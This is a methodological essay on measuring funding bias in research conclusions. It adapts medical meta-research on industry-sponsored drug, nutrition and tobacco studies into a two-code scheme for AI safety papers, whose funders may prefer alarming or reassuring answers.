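# Coding the direction of AI safety conclusions when funders prefer opposite answers

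## What conclusion coding measures and why AI safety complicates it

Conclusion coding turns the written conclusions of many studies into data. Readers, called coders, use a codebook (written rules, with examples, for classifying conclusions) to record which way each paper's conclusion points. They also record who paid for the work, then check whether papers with one kind of funding reach a certain kind of conclusion more often than papers with another.

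Medical researchers have mostly used conclusion coding to study drug companies. The same question makes sense for AI safety research, the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, because its funders include AI companies, charitable foundations and governments. But the medical version relies on the fact that drug trials involve a product the sponsor sells, and most AI safety papers involve no such product.

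### The medical template

*Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes how these studies usually work. Researchers choose a therapeutic area or drug class, collect the trials, split them by funding source and compare the outcomes. The split is often clear because most trial reports declare who funded them. Researchers have published hundreds of these comparisons since the mid-1990s.

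*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* is the standard summary of research comparing industry-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other sponsors. Andreas Lundh and four colleagues published it in 2017 through Cochrane, an organization that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. The review covers 75 papers that made this comparison, which together draw on more than 8,000 trials.

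Lundh and colleagues report their main findings as risk ratios. Here, a risk ratio is the share of industry-sponsored studies with a favorable outcome divided by the share of other studies with a favorable outcome. The ratio was 1.27 for efficacy results (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37, from 25 papers) and 1.34 for overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers). If 50 of every 100 non-industry studies concluded in favor of the product, a ratio of 1.34 would mean that 67 of every 100 industry studies did.

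Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy results and low for conclusions. They had only four papers on harms, and the interval, 0.64 to 2.93, is too wide to be very informative. The review is still hard to dismiss because industry studies looked no worse on most of the standard checks for bias, such as how the trials randomized patients and followed them up, and they reported satisfactory blinding more often than the other studies did. Grading the methods without coding the conclusions would therefore have missed the difference between the two groups.

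The pattern also isn't universal. *Industry-funded versus non-profit-funded critical care research* (Cristea, 2018) found no evidence that industry-funded trials in intensive care gave more favorable results. The amount of industry money may matter as well as its presence. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favored the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials with only industry funding (92%), compared with 85 of 106 trials that combined industry money with other funding (80%).

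All of these numbers depend on how "favorable" is defined. In the Cochrane review it means favorable to the sponsor's product. Individual codebooks are more detailed. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* (Rasmussen, Lee and Bero, 2009) coded 137 reports of cancer drug trials. It called a conclusion favorable if the trial's authors preferred the test drug to the comparator, equivalent if they described the two as about equal, and unfavorable if they preferred the comparator. This scheme is easy to apply, except that it needed a special rule for trials that set out only to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one, where "about equal" counts as a success.

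Coding the direction of a conclusion is easy when there is one product and one sponsor. A company that sells a drug obviously wants the drug to look good, so a single code can record both which way the conclusion points and whether it suits the sponsor. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, a review of trials of infant formula additives, explicitly combines the two by coding a conclusion as "positive" if a trial's authors preferred the sponsor's products over the control.

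One of the 137 reports in Rasmussen and colleagues' study was an exception because its sponsor made the comparator drug. They handled it by swapping the labels, treating the comparator as the test drug. That is reasonable for one report, but it would work poorly in a study where much of the literature has sponsors on opposite sides, as happens in head-to-head trials between two companies' drugs.

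### Results, conclusions and recommendations

A coder has to choose among at least three parts of a paper to code. The result is what the study measured, the conclusion is what the authors say the result shows, and the recommendation is what they say somebody should do about it. These can differ in direction, and funding seems to have a good deal to do with where they differ.

Rasmussen and colleagues coded a cancer drug report's result as favorable only when the main efficacy measure showed a statistically significant advantage for the test drug, apart from the special rule for equivalence trials. By that standard, 80 reports (58%) had favorable results. But 98 reports (72%) had favorable conclusions, so at least 18 had a favorable conclusion without a favorable main result. Some of these conclusions may have been justified, since a drug that works no better can still have milder side effects.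 In the Cochrane review, results and conclusions agreed less often in industry-sponsored studies than in others (risk ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98), which suggests that sponsorship also plays a part, though only six papers had data on this.

A sharper test holds the evidence roughly constant. *Cochrane reviews compared with industry supported meta-analyses and other meta-analyses* (Jørgensen, Hilden and Gøtzsche, 2006) matched Cochrane reviews with reviews from ordinary journals that compared the same two drugs for the same disease within two years of each other. The eight journal reviews with industry support estimated, on average, about the same treatment effect as their Cochrane counterparts. Seven of the eight stated a conclusion, and all seven recommended the newer drug without reservations, which none of the matching Cochrane reviews did.

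Two reviews can report the same trial results and still leave readers with different impressions. For example, two reviews compared enoxaparin, a blood thinner, with ordinary heparin in patients with acute coronary syndrome. Both drew on the same two trials, with 7,081 patients, and both found a significant benefit from enoxaparin. The Cochrane review noted that heparin was cheaper and called for new trials with longer follow-up. The other review, whose authors had industry support, cited an economic study in which enoxaparin lowered the total cost of care.

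This was a small sample, and the coders knew which review was which. A less closely matched follow-up, *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support*, found a weaker version of the pattern. In it, 40% of industry-supported reviews recommended the experimental drug without reservation, compared with 22% of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. The matched comparison is probably better for showing how wording can shift when the data stay the same, but it is much worse for estimating how often that happens.

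Recommendations need a column of their own for a duller reason, which is that many papers don't make any. Ornelas, Pazini and colleagues (2024), in *Conclusions of clinical trials assessing monoclonal antibodies and sponsored by pharmaceutical industry*, coded 82 trials, all with industry money. They found favorable conclusions in 63 of them (77%) but a recommendation for clinical practice in only 23 (28%). A coder who treated "recommends the drug" as the test of a favorable conclusion would have thrown away most of the sample. (With no trials from other funders to set beside these, the 77% by itself reveals nothing about the effect of funding.)

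### Three kinds of claim with no favorable side

AI safety papers make many sorts of claim, but three matter most for a study of funding. Some are about how large a risk is. Some are about timelines, meaning when AI systems will reach some level of ability. Others are about whether an alignment method works, an alignment method being a technique for getting an AI system to behave as its developers intend. Here is an invented example of each:

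- Risk level: "Experts put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 5%."
- Timelines: "AI systems will be able to do most office work by 2040."
- Efficacy: "The new training method cuts the share of deceptive answers from 20% to 5%."

To code each claim as favorable or unfavorable, a coder has to know what it is favorable or unfavorable to, and the first claim has no product in it. Whether 5% is good news depends on what the reader expected. It is alarming if an earlier estimate was 1% and reassuring if an earlier estimate was 20%. The claim gets a direction only from a reference point, which is the threshold, earlier estimate or rival method against which the coder judges it.

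The date in the second claim has the same problem, since 2040 is soon for someone who expected 2070 and late for someone who expected 2030. Unlike the first claim, it can also be either good or bad news. An early date is alarming if the danger is that nobody will be ready, but a company looking for investors may welcome it.

The third claim looks most like a drug trial, because the paper tests a method and reports whether it worked, but the medical scheme still only partly fits. Suppose two teams obtain exactly this result. One writes that the method removes three quarters of deceptive answers and is a promising safeguard. The other writes that one answer in twenty is still deceptive after the best available training, so nobody should rely on it. These conclusions point in opposite directions, yet both teams could defend what they wrote, as both sides could in the enoxaparin case. The funder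 also need not be the method's developer. It may be a foundation that wants to know whether current safeguards are adequate, and possibly suspects they aren't.

So the codes for AI safety have to describe the claim itself. A conclusion is alarming if it presents danger as greater or nearer, or protection as weaker, than a stated reference point. It is reassuring if it presents danger as smaller or more distant, or protection as stronger. The coder records this conclusion direction (alarming, neutral or reassuring) without regard to who paid. The funder preference, meaning the conclusion the funder would like, has to be established separately.

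Skipping that second step can hide a real effect. Suppose funder A prefers alarming answers, funder B prefers reassuring ones, and each pays for 100 studies. A's studies reach 65 alarming conclusions and 35 reassuring ones, while B's reach 35 alarming and 65 reassuring. In a comparison group of 100 studies whose funders have no known preference, the split is 50 to 50. An analyst who groups A and B together as "interested funders" finds 100 alarming conclusions in 200 studies, or 50%, and reports a risk ratio of 1.0. Yet each funder got the answer it wanted 65% of the time, which is 1.3 times the rate in the comparison group and about as large an effect as the one in the Cochrane review. This problem is rare in drug research, because nearly all sponsors want the same kind of answer about the product being tested.

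### What researchers have counted so far

Researchers have measured a fair amount about money in AI and in neighboring technology research. They have mostly counted ties, citations and topics.

In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) measured industry ties by labeling author affiliations on 58,687 papers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. At least one author had an industry affiliation on 27.65% of the papers, and by 2024 the share had passed one in three. They did not examine whether papers with industry authors present their findings differently, but they offer their dataset to others who want to study that question.

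Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, tracked grants and other direct funding rather than employers, using the acknowledgments in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The industry-funded share rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers reached high citation rates, compared with 4% of papers with other funders and 2% of papers with no recorded funding. If conclusions do lean toward funders, the papers that lean may also be the more widely read ones.

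The two studies both cover ACL and EMNLP, the main NLP conferences, but report very different figures. Bosten and Kleinberg find industry authors on 32% and 35% of the papers, while Gnewuch and Ruas find industry funding on about 11% of the NLP papers. The years don't match, so the comparison is rough, but most of the gap surely comes from how each study defines an industry tie. A salary from Google counts in the first study but may not appear in the second, which relies on funding statements and treats its figures as a lower bound.

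Disclosure is an even worse problem, at least in social media research. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals against public records of funding, collaboration and employment. They found that 49% had an author with a recent tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but only 20% showed any such tie in the published text. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. A coder who trusted the declarations would put many industry-tied papers into the comparison group, making any real difference between the groups look smaller than it is. Drug trial reports usually declare their sponsor, but coders can't assume the same disclosure here.

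Topics come closest to the content of the research. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) selected 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from 9,439 generative AI papers by five companies and six American universities, then sorted them into eight categories with the help of an OpenAI model, o3-mini. Company research was increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release. Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers dealt with high-stakes matters in deployed systems, such as persuasion, misinformation and medical or financial use. Bak-Coleman and colleagues similarly found that, in their own field, industry ties were unusually common in work on how people share misinformation and sparse in work on platform dynamics, where harms from platform design would be likely to show up.

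A skewed choice of topics is a form of influence, arguably a more effective one than slanted conclusions, but it doesn't show which way the conclusions point. A company lab that publishes mainly on alignment could be reporting that its methods work or that they keep failing, and a tally of topics would look the same either way. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave bias in framings and findings within a topic to future work. Citation counts and affiliation labels don't record the direction of conclusions either, so we can't tell from any of these figures whether the funders of AI safety research tend to get the answers they would like.

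It would be worth coding the conclusions in the sample that Strauss and colleagues built and comparing the 383 company papers with the 795 university papers, but the university papers are not automatically a neutral comparison group. Gnewuch and Ruas found that non-profit or public funders supported 51% of the papers in their conference sample for 2018 to 2022. Such a funder probably has no stake in the answer in most of computer science, but in AI safety it may be a foundation that exists because its founders think AI is dangerous.

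## Coding what a study concludes separately from whom it suits

The direction of a study's conclusion and the direction its funder would prefer get separate codes. Different people should assign them, because knowing who funded a study may influence how a coder reads an ambiguous sentence.

The method has four steps:

1. Coders who don't know the funder read the conclusion and record its direction, d. They enter +1 for alarming, 0 for neutral and −1 for reassuring.
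2. Other coders, who haven't read the conclusion, record the funder preference, p, on the same scale. They enter +1 if the funder would like an alarming answer, −1 if it would like a reassuring one, and 0 if it has no known preference.
3. Once both columns are final, an analyst multiplies them: f = d × p.
4. The analyst compares each funder's studies with the comparison group, which is the set of studies on the same question with p = 0.

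A product of +1 means the conclusion is funder-favorable, and −1 means the funder got the opposite of what it wanted.

| | Funder prefers alarm (p = +1) | No known preference (p = 0) | Funder prefers reassurance (p = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming conclusion (d = +1) | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Neutral conclusion (d = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reassuring conclusion (d = −1) | −1 | 0 | +1 |

Suppose a company pays for a test of its own chatbot's safeguards, and the funder coders judge that the company would like to hear that the safeguards work, so p = −1. If the paper concludes that they hold up better than a rival's, d = −1 as well, and the product is +1. If a foundation expects safeguards to fail (p = +1) and pays for a paper that says they do (d = +1), the product is also +1, because each paper suits its funder even though the two reach opposite conclusions.

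A product of zero can mean either that an interested funder got a neutral conclusion or that the funder had no known preference. So the analyst has to keep both original columns, not just the product. Otherwise the comparison group's conclusions would be lost, since its products are all zero and only its d codes record the direction of each conclusion.

A funder's preferred direction also depends on the claim. The same company might want a reassuring conclusion about its safeguards and an alarming one about timelines, namely that powerful AI will arrive early. Establishing these preferences from evidence is a separate task, but it must be done for each claim.

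Asking one coder whether each conclusion suits its funder would be quicker, but the coder would have to know the funder while judging the wording. There would also be no comparison group, because a conclusion can't suit or disappoint a funder that has no preference.

### Antipsychotic trials with the drug names removed

Medical researchers encountered funders who preferred opposite answers when drug companies began testing their products against each other. By the early 2000s, several companies were selling newer, second-generation antipsychotics for schizophrenia, and trials comparing the same two drugs kept reaching contradictory conclusions. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) examined whether the drug a trial favored depended on who had funded it.

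They searched MEDLINE, a database of medical papers, and the proceedings of conferences that members of their group had attended. They found 42 reports of trials comparing these drugs with one another. In 32 of them, a company that made one of the drugs had paid for some or all of the work. Two of those had no abstract, which left 30 to rate.

Two physicians, a psychiatrist and an internist, did the rating. Neither had helped to design the exercise or knew who had sponsored which trial. The team first replaced the drug names in each abstract with DRUG A and DRUG B and the doses with an "x". The sponsor's drug was sometimes A and sometimes B, so the letters gave nothing away. Each physician then scored the abstract on a six-point scale. If A is the sponsor's drug, the points mean roughly this:

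1. B is strongly preferred and should be the standard treatment.
2. B is preferred, but A might be promising in some circumstances.
3. The drugs are about equal, but A is disappointing because B has minor advantages.
4. The drugs are about equal, but A is successful because of minor advantages.
5. A is preferred, but it needs more trials, may cost more, or has some similar drawback.
6. A is strongly preferred and should be the standard treatment.

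Both physicians judged that the outcome favored the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30 abstracts (90%). If each side were equally likely to win, a split at least that lopsided would occur about once in 120,000 sets of 30. Of the 21 peer-reviewed abstracts, 19 (also about 90%) favored the sponsor's drug.

The physicians always agreed on which drug an abstract favored, and their scores never differed by more than one point. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was a perfect 1.0 for the side favored. It was only 0.44 for the exact score, because a 5 from one physician and a 6 from the other counted as a disagreement.

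This is in effect the two-code method. The makers of olanzapine and risperidone each want their own drug to be judged better, so they want opposite answers. Let d be +1 when the abstract favors drug A and −1 when it favors drug B, and let p be +1 when A's maker paid for the study and −1 when B's maker did. The physicians coded d without knowing p. The product dp was +1 in 27 of 30 cases, meaning that the abstract favored the funder's drug.

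AI safety coders should probably not copy the scale, however, because it has no neutral midpoint. Coders have to assign even an abstract that calls two drugs about equal to one side, based on some minor advantage, so the 27 include any near-ties in which the sponsor's drug had a slight edge. Forcing a choice is tolerable for drug trials, where authors usually mention such an edge. But a paper whose risk estimate is close to earlier ones is neutral, and a forced choice would count it as evidence for one side.

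Heres and colleagues also had no comparison group. Nine of the 42 trials had no company funding, but they were mostly small (9 to 113 patients per treatment group), and the physicians did not rate them. The 90% figure therefore shows that sponsors mostly got the answer they would like, but not what trials with disinterested funders would have concluded about the same drugs.

### When the abstract and the findings differ

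The physicians rated abstracts, which can misstate what a trial found. Critics made this point in a published reply, citing two trials that compared olanzapine with risperidone. In the trial sponsored by olanzapine's maker, the drugs did not differ on 21 of 25 measures of efficacy, but the abstract emphasized that olanzapine worked better. In the trial sponsored by risperidone's maker, the drugs did not differ on 33 of 37 measures, including those the researchers had chosen in advance as most important, but the abstract emphasized that risperidone worked better.

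Heres and colleagues make much the same point. They warn that reading only the abstract isn't enough to understand a study's findings, and they ask peer reviewers to check that the abstract is a balanced summary. The objection limits what the ratings mean but doesn't undermine them. The sponsor's drug won in 90% of the abstracts, which doesn't mean it won 90% of the trials.

Coders can solve this by giving the result and the conclusion separate d codes. With risperidone as drug A, a coder might reasonably code both trials' results as 0 and their conclusions as −1 and +1. Comparing the columns would then show that the disagreement is mostly over what to emphasize.

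Sometimes the two columns point in different directions. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pools animal experiments on statins, which are cholesterol-lowering drugs. Conclusions were favorable in 18 of 19 studies with industry sponsorship and 21 of 28 without it, a borderline difference that could be due to chance (risk ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.60). Yet the studies without industry sponsorship reported larger benefits. Anyone who coded only the conclusions or only the results would have been misled about the other.

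Agreement between the columns doesn't prove a study unbiased either, because a funder can influence the result before anyone writes it up. Two of the antipsychotic authors read the full reports, this time knowing the sponsors, and looked for design choices that might have helped the sponsor's drug. Risperidone causes more side effects at high doses without working any better. Its maker's trials used 2 to 6 mg a day, while competitors' trials consistently used higher doses, some up to 12 mg. Heres and colleagues stress that most of the problems they found were subtle and that they can't prove any of them changed a result. Still, an AI company could similarly choose easy tests for its own safeguards, and a paper that reported the scores accurately would get the same code for its result and its conclusion.

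### Why "industry-funded" can hide an industry effect

Head-to-head drug trials also show what happens when an analyst records that a funder has a stake but not which side it is on. Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007), in *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, coded 192 randomized trials published between 1999 and 2005 that compared a statin with another statin or with a non-statin drug.

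They chose which drug a result had to support to count as "favorable" by a rule that ignores the funder. In a trial of two statins, the "test" drug is always the one that US regulators approved more recently. In a trial of a statin against something else, it is always the statin. The labels therefore don't need to be swapped when the comparator's maker is paying, as Rasmussen and colleagues had to do for one report. Letting +1 mean "alarming" for every funder serves the same purpose in AI safety. Either side could get the plus sign, as long as the choice is the same for all funders.

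One coder saw everything, including the funding statements, while the other did not see who had funded the trial or what financial ties its authors had. They agreed closely (weighted kappa between 0.80 and 0.97 across the items they both coded), which is modest evidence that knowing the funder did not change the first coder's reading much. Conclusions favored the test drug in 49% of the trials and the comparator in 15%, and treated the two as about equal in 36%.

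Industry had funded 95 of the trials. Bero and colleagues compared all the other trials, including the many that disclosed no funding, with these 95 and found no clear association between industry funding and conclusions (odds ratio 0.73, 95% confidence interval 0.36 to 1.46). A group's odds are its number of favorable conclusions divided by its number of other conclusions. The odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's, so 1 means no difference. An analyst who made only this comparison could have reported that industry money made little difference.

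Within the 95 industry trials, though, funding from the test drug's maker was associated with conclusions favoring the test drug, with an odds ratio of 34.55 (7.09 to 168.4), and with results favoring it, with an odds ratio of 20.16 (4.37 to 92.98). The intervals are very wide, so 34.55 is not a good estimate of the size of the effect, but even the lower bound of 7.09 is a large odds ratio.

Both findings are true because the industry trials include two groups whose results lean in opposite directions. Suppose makers of the test drug fund 60 trials, and 48 favor the test drug (80%, or odds of 4). Makers of the comparator fund another 40, and only 4 favor the test drug (10%, or odds of 1/9). The odds ratio between these groups is 36. When they are combined, 52 of the 100 industry trials favor the test drug, which hides the difference between the groups. If 44 of 100 non-industry trials also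 favor it, the odds ratio for non-industry against industry trials is (44/56) ÷ (52/48), or 0.73.

The "industry or not" comparison records only whether p is zero. It discards the sign of p, which is the information that matters.

Hidden funding is unlikely to explain the pattern. Bero and colleagues calculate that the difference would disappear only if the comparator's maker had secretly paid for nearly all the favorable trials that disclosed no funder, and the test drug's maker for nearly all the rest. Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Companies may have tested their own drug at a relatively strong dose, since a review of 42 statin trials found that almost all compared doses that weren't equivalent. Companies may also have withheld trials whose results they disliked.

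### How the nutrition researchers kept the codes apart

Unlike either of these drug studies, *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues, 2007) had a separate person code the funders without knowing the conclusions. It covered 206 articles on the health effects of soft drinks, juice and milk, of which 111 declared their funding.

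The study coordinator gave two of the researchers the abstract and discussion of each article, without the title, journal, authors or sponsor. They independently classified the conclusion as favorable, neutral or unfavorable to the drink, then met to settle their differences. A third researcher received only a list of each article's sponsors and the type of drink. He looked up the sponsors and recorded whether a positive finding would serve their commercial interest ("benefit"), whether a negative one would ("antagonism"), or whether they had nothing at stake ("no relationship"). These three categories correspond to p codes of +1, −1 and 0. The team excluded articles if either conclusion coder already knew who had sponsored them.

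Lesser and colleagues included the antagonism code because children who drink more milk tend to drink fewer soft drinks, and vice versa, so a dairy organization might welcome bad news about soft drinks. One article with only industry funding fit this description. Its conclusion was unfavorable to the drink but stood to benefit its sponsor, so for the main calculations they reclassified it as favorable to the sponsor (−1 × −1 = +1 in the notation used here), as they had planned beforehand.

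The separation was about as good as a small team could manage, but it had some gaps. The coordinator, who selected the articles and prepared the texts, also read the funding statements. Only one person coded the sponsors, so his judgment could not be checked against anyone else's. When the conclusion coders could not agree, the article was coded as neutral, which mixes balanced articles with articles that the coders found confusing. An AI safety codebook should have separate codes for "neutral" and "coders disagree".

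Articles with only industry funding had 7.61 times the odds of a favorable rather than an unfavorable conclusion, compared with articles that had no industry funding (95% confidence interval 1.27 to 45.73). Critics quoted in Womack's *Nutrition data follow sponsorship* objected that the analysis didn't account for study quality. The team had coded the US Department of Agriculture as associated with industry, because it promotes some farm products, and left the articles it funded out of the main comparison. One of the critics, Klurfeld, also objected that the department's research arms don't promote any particular food.

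Separate codes make that kind of dispute much easier to handle. A skeptic can change the department's code to "no relationship" and rerun the analysis without anyone rereading an article. If the coders had recorded only whether each conclusion suited its sponsor, they would have had to start over. Disputes about what a funder wants will surely be more common in AI safety than in research on milk.

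### Neutral conclusions need their own column

The medical studies differ in how they code neutral conclusions. Bero and colleagues grouped "about equal" with unfavorable. Lesser and colleagues grouped neutral with favorable in one calculation and excluded neutral articles from another, and got similar odds ratios (6.18 and 7.61).

When funders prefer opposite answers, counting neutral conclusions with either side biases the comparison between funders. Suppose funders A and B each pay for 100 studies, with A preferring alarming answers and B reassuring ones. Each set contains 40 alarming conclusions, 20 neutral and 40 reassuring, so the funders' results don't differ. If the analyst counts neutral with reassuring, 40% of A's studies and 60% of B's look favorable to their funder, and B appears to get its preferred answer more often. Counting neutral with alarming makes A appear to do so instead.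 It's safer to report all three shares for each funder, and to check whether leaving out the neutral studies changes the comparison.

### Two cases with the same 70%

The share of funder-favorable conclusions can't show whose studies are unusual, as two invented cases illustrate. In both, funders A and B again have opposite preferences and pay for 100 studies each, and the comparison group has another 100. For simplicity, no conclusion is neutral.

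| | Even case | Lopsided case |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming, funder A | 70 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Alarming, funder B | 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Alarming, comparison group | 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Alarming, A and B together | 100 of 200 (50%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Funder-favorable, A and B together | 140 of 200 (70%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |

The even case has the same pattern as the earlier example in which each funder got the conclusion it preferred 65% of the time. Pooling the studies hides the effect, but 70% of the products are +1. Each funder's studies differ from the comparison group by 20 percentage points in the direction that funder prefers.

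In the lopsided case, A has 60 funder-favorable conclusions and B has 80, which again makes 70% overall. A's studies match the comparison group exactly, but B's are 40 points less alarming. Pooling would again mislead, because it would show funded studies as a group leaning 20 points toward reassurance, which is half of B's difference and wrongly attributes part of it to A.

The 70% is the same because it depends only on the gap between the funders. If a and b are the alarming shares for A and B, and both fund the same number of studies, then

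funder-favorable share = ½ + (a − b)/2.

The gap is 40 points in both cases (70 minus 30, and 60 minus 20), so the share is 50% plus 20 points in each. The formula doesn't include the comparison group, so an analyst has to compare a and b separately with that group to tell which funder's studies stand out.

With 100 studies per group, the difference of zero between A and the comparison group in the lopsided case has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points, so A might have a moderate effect that the sample is too small to reveal. The 40-point difference for B has a margin of about 12 points, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

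### Could a one-sided literature simply be right?

A high share of funder-favorable conclusions does not prove bias, because the funder may prefer the answer that is true. If the evidence on a question is alarming, honest studies will mostly reach alarming conclusions, and these will suit a funder who prefers alarming answers.

The problem gets worse when one side funds more research than the other. Suppose A prefers alarming conclusions and pays for 150 studies, while B prefers reassuring ones and pays for 50. If 80% of the studies are alarming in both groups and in the comparison group, funding makes no difference. But 120 of A's studies and 10 of B's favor their funder, or 65% of the 200. An analyst who expected 50% would wrongly report a funding effect. Comparing each funder's studies with the comparison group avoids this error, because the share of alarming conclusions is the same in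 all three groups.

Opposed funders also help with the objection. If A's studies mostly say yes and B's mostly say no to the same question, the facts can't explain both. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) uses this idea to compare psychiatric trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different sponsors. In one of the paper's examples, reported by ScienceBlog, the antidepressant Effexor was found more effective than Prozac in 12 of 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Three trials are very few, but which drug is actually better doesn't depend on who funds the trial.

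Across her data, Oostrom estimates that a drug looks substantially more effective when its maker sponsors the trial. The trials' observable characteristics don't explain the difference, but publication bias, the tendency for some results to get published more easily than others, is an important part of it. So each published trial could be honest while the published set as a whole is misleading. Conclusion coding can detect the resulting pattern but can't recover the unpublished trials.

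The argument works only if the studies address the same question. Two trials of Effexor against Prozac are easy to match. Coders might call a foundation's paper on the risk of human extinction alarming and a company's paper on how often its chatbot gives harmful advice reassuring, but the papers address different questions, so the difference may come entirely from the topic. Analysts should therefore compare conclusions within the same type of claim, with similar reference points, and preferably within the same few years, since an honest answer about AI can change quickly.

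The comparison group can't settle who is right. Litman, Gortmaker and colleagues coded 133 articles on whether sugary drinks harm health, a question closer to a risk claim in AI safety than any drug trial is. Independent studies reached a "strong" or "qualified" conclusion that the drinks do harm 82% of the time, compared with 7% for studies with industry ties. Litman and colleagues conclude that the industry-related research appears biased toward underestimating the harm. That's a sensible reading, but it relies on trusting the independent studies. The counts alone would look the same if independent researchers were exaggerating. Deciding between these explanations requires examining the evidence about sugary drinks itself.

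The comparison group may also be less neutral than it looks. Suppose many of its studies in the lopsided case turn out to have support from donors who worry about AI, and only 40% of studies whose funders have no preference are alarming. Then A's studies, at 60%, are 20 points above that baseline, and B's, at 20%, are 20 points below it. The analyst would have to withdraw the claim that only B's studies stand out, even though no conclusion code has changed. The 40-point gap between A and B would also stay the same, so it is the safer figure to lead with when readers have reason to doubt that the comparison group is neutral.

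## Working out which answer each funder prefers

If the funder code, p, has the wrong sign, the product of the two codes will classify every conclusion that pleased the funder as one that disappointed it. What the funder sells is an obvious but imperfect guide to p. A company should want good news about its own product and bad news about a competitor's, but medical researchers have recorded ties to competing companies in several disputes, and this assumption was not always right.

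### Rival drug makers who didn't seem to want bad news

In the mid-1990s, doctors disagreed about whether calcium-channel antagonists, a class of blood pressure drugs, were safe. Stelfox and colleagues (1998), in *Conflict-of-Interest in the Debate over Calcium-Channel Antagonists*, collected articles on the dispute published from March 1995 to September 1996 and classified each as supportive, neutral or critical. They also asked the authors about their financial relationships with makers of these drugs and makers of competing drugs, such as beta-blockers and diuretics.

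Stelfox and colleagues found that 96% of authors who supported calcium-channel antagonists had ties to makers of these drugs, compared with 60% of neutral authors and 37% of critical ones. This fits the guess that companies prefer conclusions that favor their own products. If competitors preferred criticism of the drugs, we would expect critics to have ties to other drug companies. But when the researchers counted ties to any drug company, supportive authors still had the most (100%), followed by neutral authors (67%) and critics (43%).

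Subtracting one set of percentages from the other shows that 4% of supporters, 7% of neutral authors and 6% of critics had ties only to companies that did not make the disputed drugs. These are too few to tell us much about what competitors wanted. In an opinion piece for CAUT, Canada's association of university teachers, the ethicist Arthur Schafer notes that even authors with ties to competitors were less critical of the drugs than authors with no industry ties.

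The same thing happened ten years later with rosiglitazone, GlaxoSmithKline's diabetes drug, whose main competitor was pioglitazone, from Eli Lilly and Takeda. A 2007 meta-analysis linked rosiglitazone to heart attacks. Wang, McCoy and colleagues (2010), in *Association between industry affiliation and position on cardiovascular risk with rosiglitazone*, found 202 articles that commented on the risk. One reviewer recorded each author's ties by company and then blocked them out of the files, so two reviewers graded the articles without seeing the ties.

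After merging repeat contributions, they had 180 authors. Of these, 31 thought rosiglitazone did not raise the risk of heart attacks, 65 thought it did, and 84 were neutral. Wang and colleagues report what share of each camp had ties. A funding study needs the figures the other way around, as the share of tied authors who took each view, and their counts allow that for the 96 authors who took a side:

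| Authors who took a side | Thought rosiglitazone did not raise the risk |
|---|---|
| Tie to rosiglitazone's maker | 27 of 40 (68%) |
| No tie to rosiglitazone's maker | 4 of 56 (7%) |
| Tie to a maker of pioglitazone | 20 of 34 (59%) |
| No tie to a maker of pioglitazone | 11 of 62 (18%) |

Most authors with ties to a pioglitazone maker did not express alarm about rosiglitazone, although a coder might assume that pioglitazone's makers wanted them to. This is probably because many of them also took money from GlaxoSmithKline, which made rosiglitazone. Among authors with ties to a pioglitazone maker, 82% also had ties to GlaxoSmithKline. If that share holds for the 34 authors in the table, only about six had ties to a pioglitazone maker alone. Wang and colleagues therefore say they could not work out the separate effect of those ties.

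Their data does contain one sign of it, though. Twenty-nine articles strongly recommended using pioglitazone instead of rosiglitazone, and 25 of those (86%) had authors with ties to a pioglitazone maker. Across all 202 articles, only 45% had authors with ties to any drug company. Ties to a pioglitazone maker were therefore associated with recommending pioglitazone, but not noticeably with alarm about rosiglitazone. A single preference code for "pioglitazone maker" would have been wrong about one of these two claims.

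### Which side were drug companies on in the e-cigarette debate?

Research on tobacco harm reduction, the idea that smokers should switch to supposedly safer products such as e-cigarettes or smokeless tobacco, is the hardest case for the obvious guess about which answer a funder prefers. In *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Stance on Tobacco Harm Reduction*, Hendlin, Vora and colleagues (2019) coded 826 journal articles from 1992 to 2016. More than half were letters, commentaries and other pieces without new data. Two investigators coded each article's stance, and a research assistant recorded disclosed funding and affiliations without having seen the content.

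| Disclosed funding or affiliation | Supported harm reduction | Neutral or mixed | Opposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-cigarette industry (57 articles) | 93% | 4% | 4% |
| Tobacco industry (59 articles) | 92% | 7% | 2% |
| Pharmaceutical industry (124 articles) | 71% | 6% | 23% |
| None of these | 41% | 10% | 49% |

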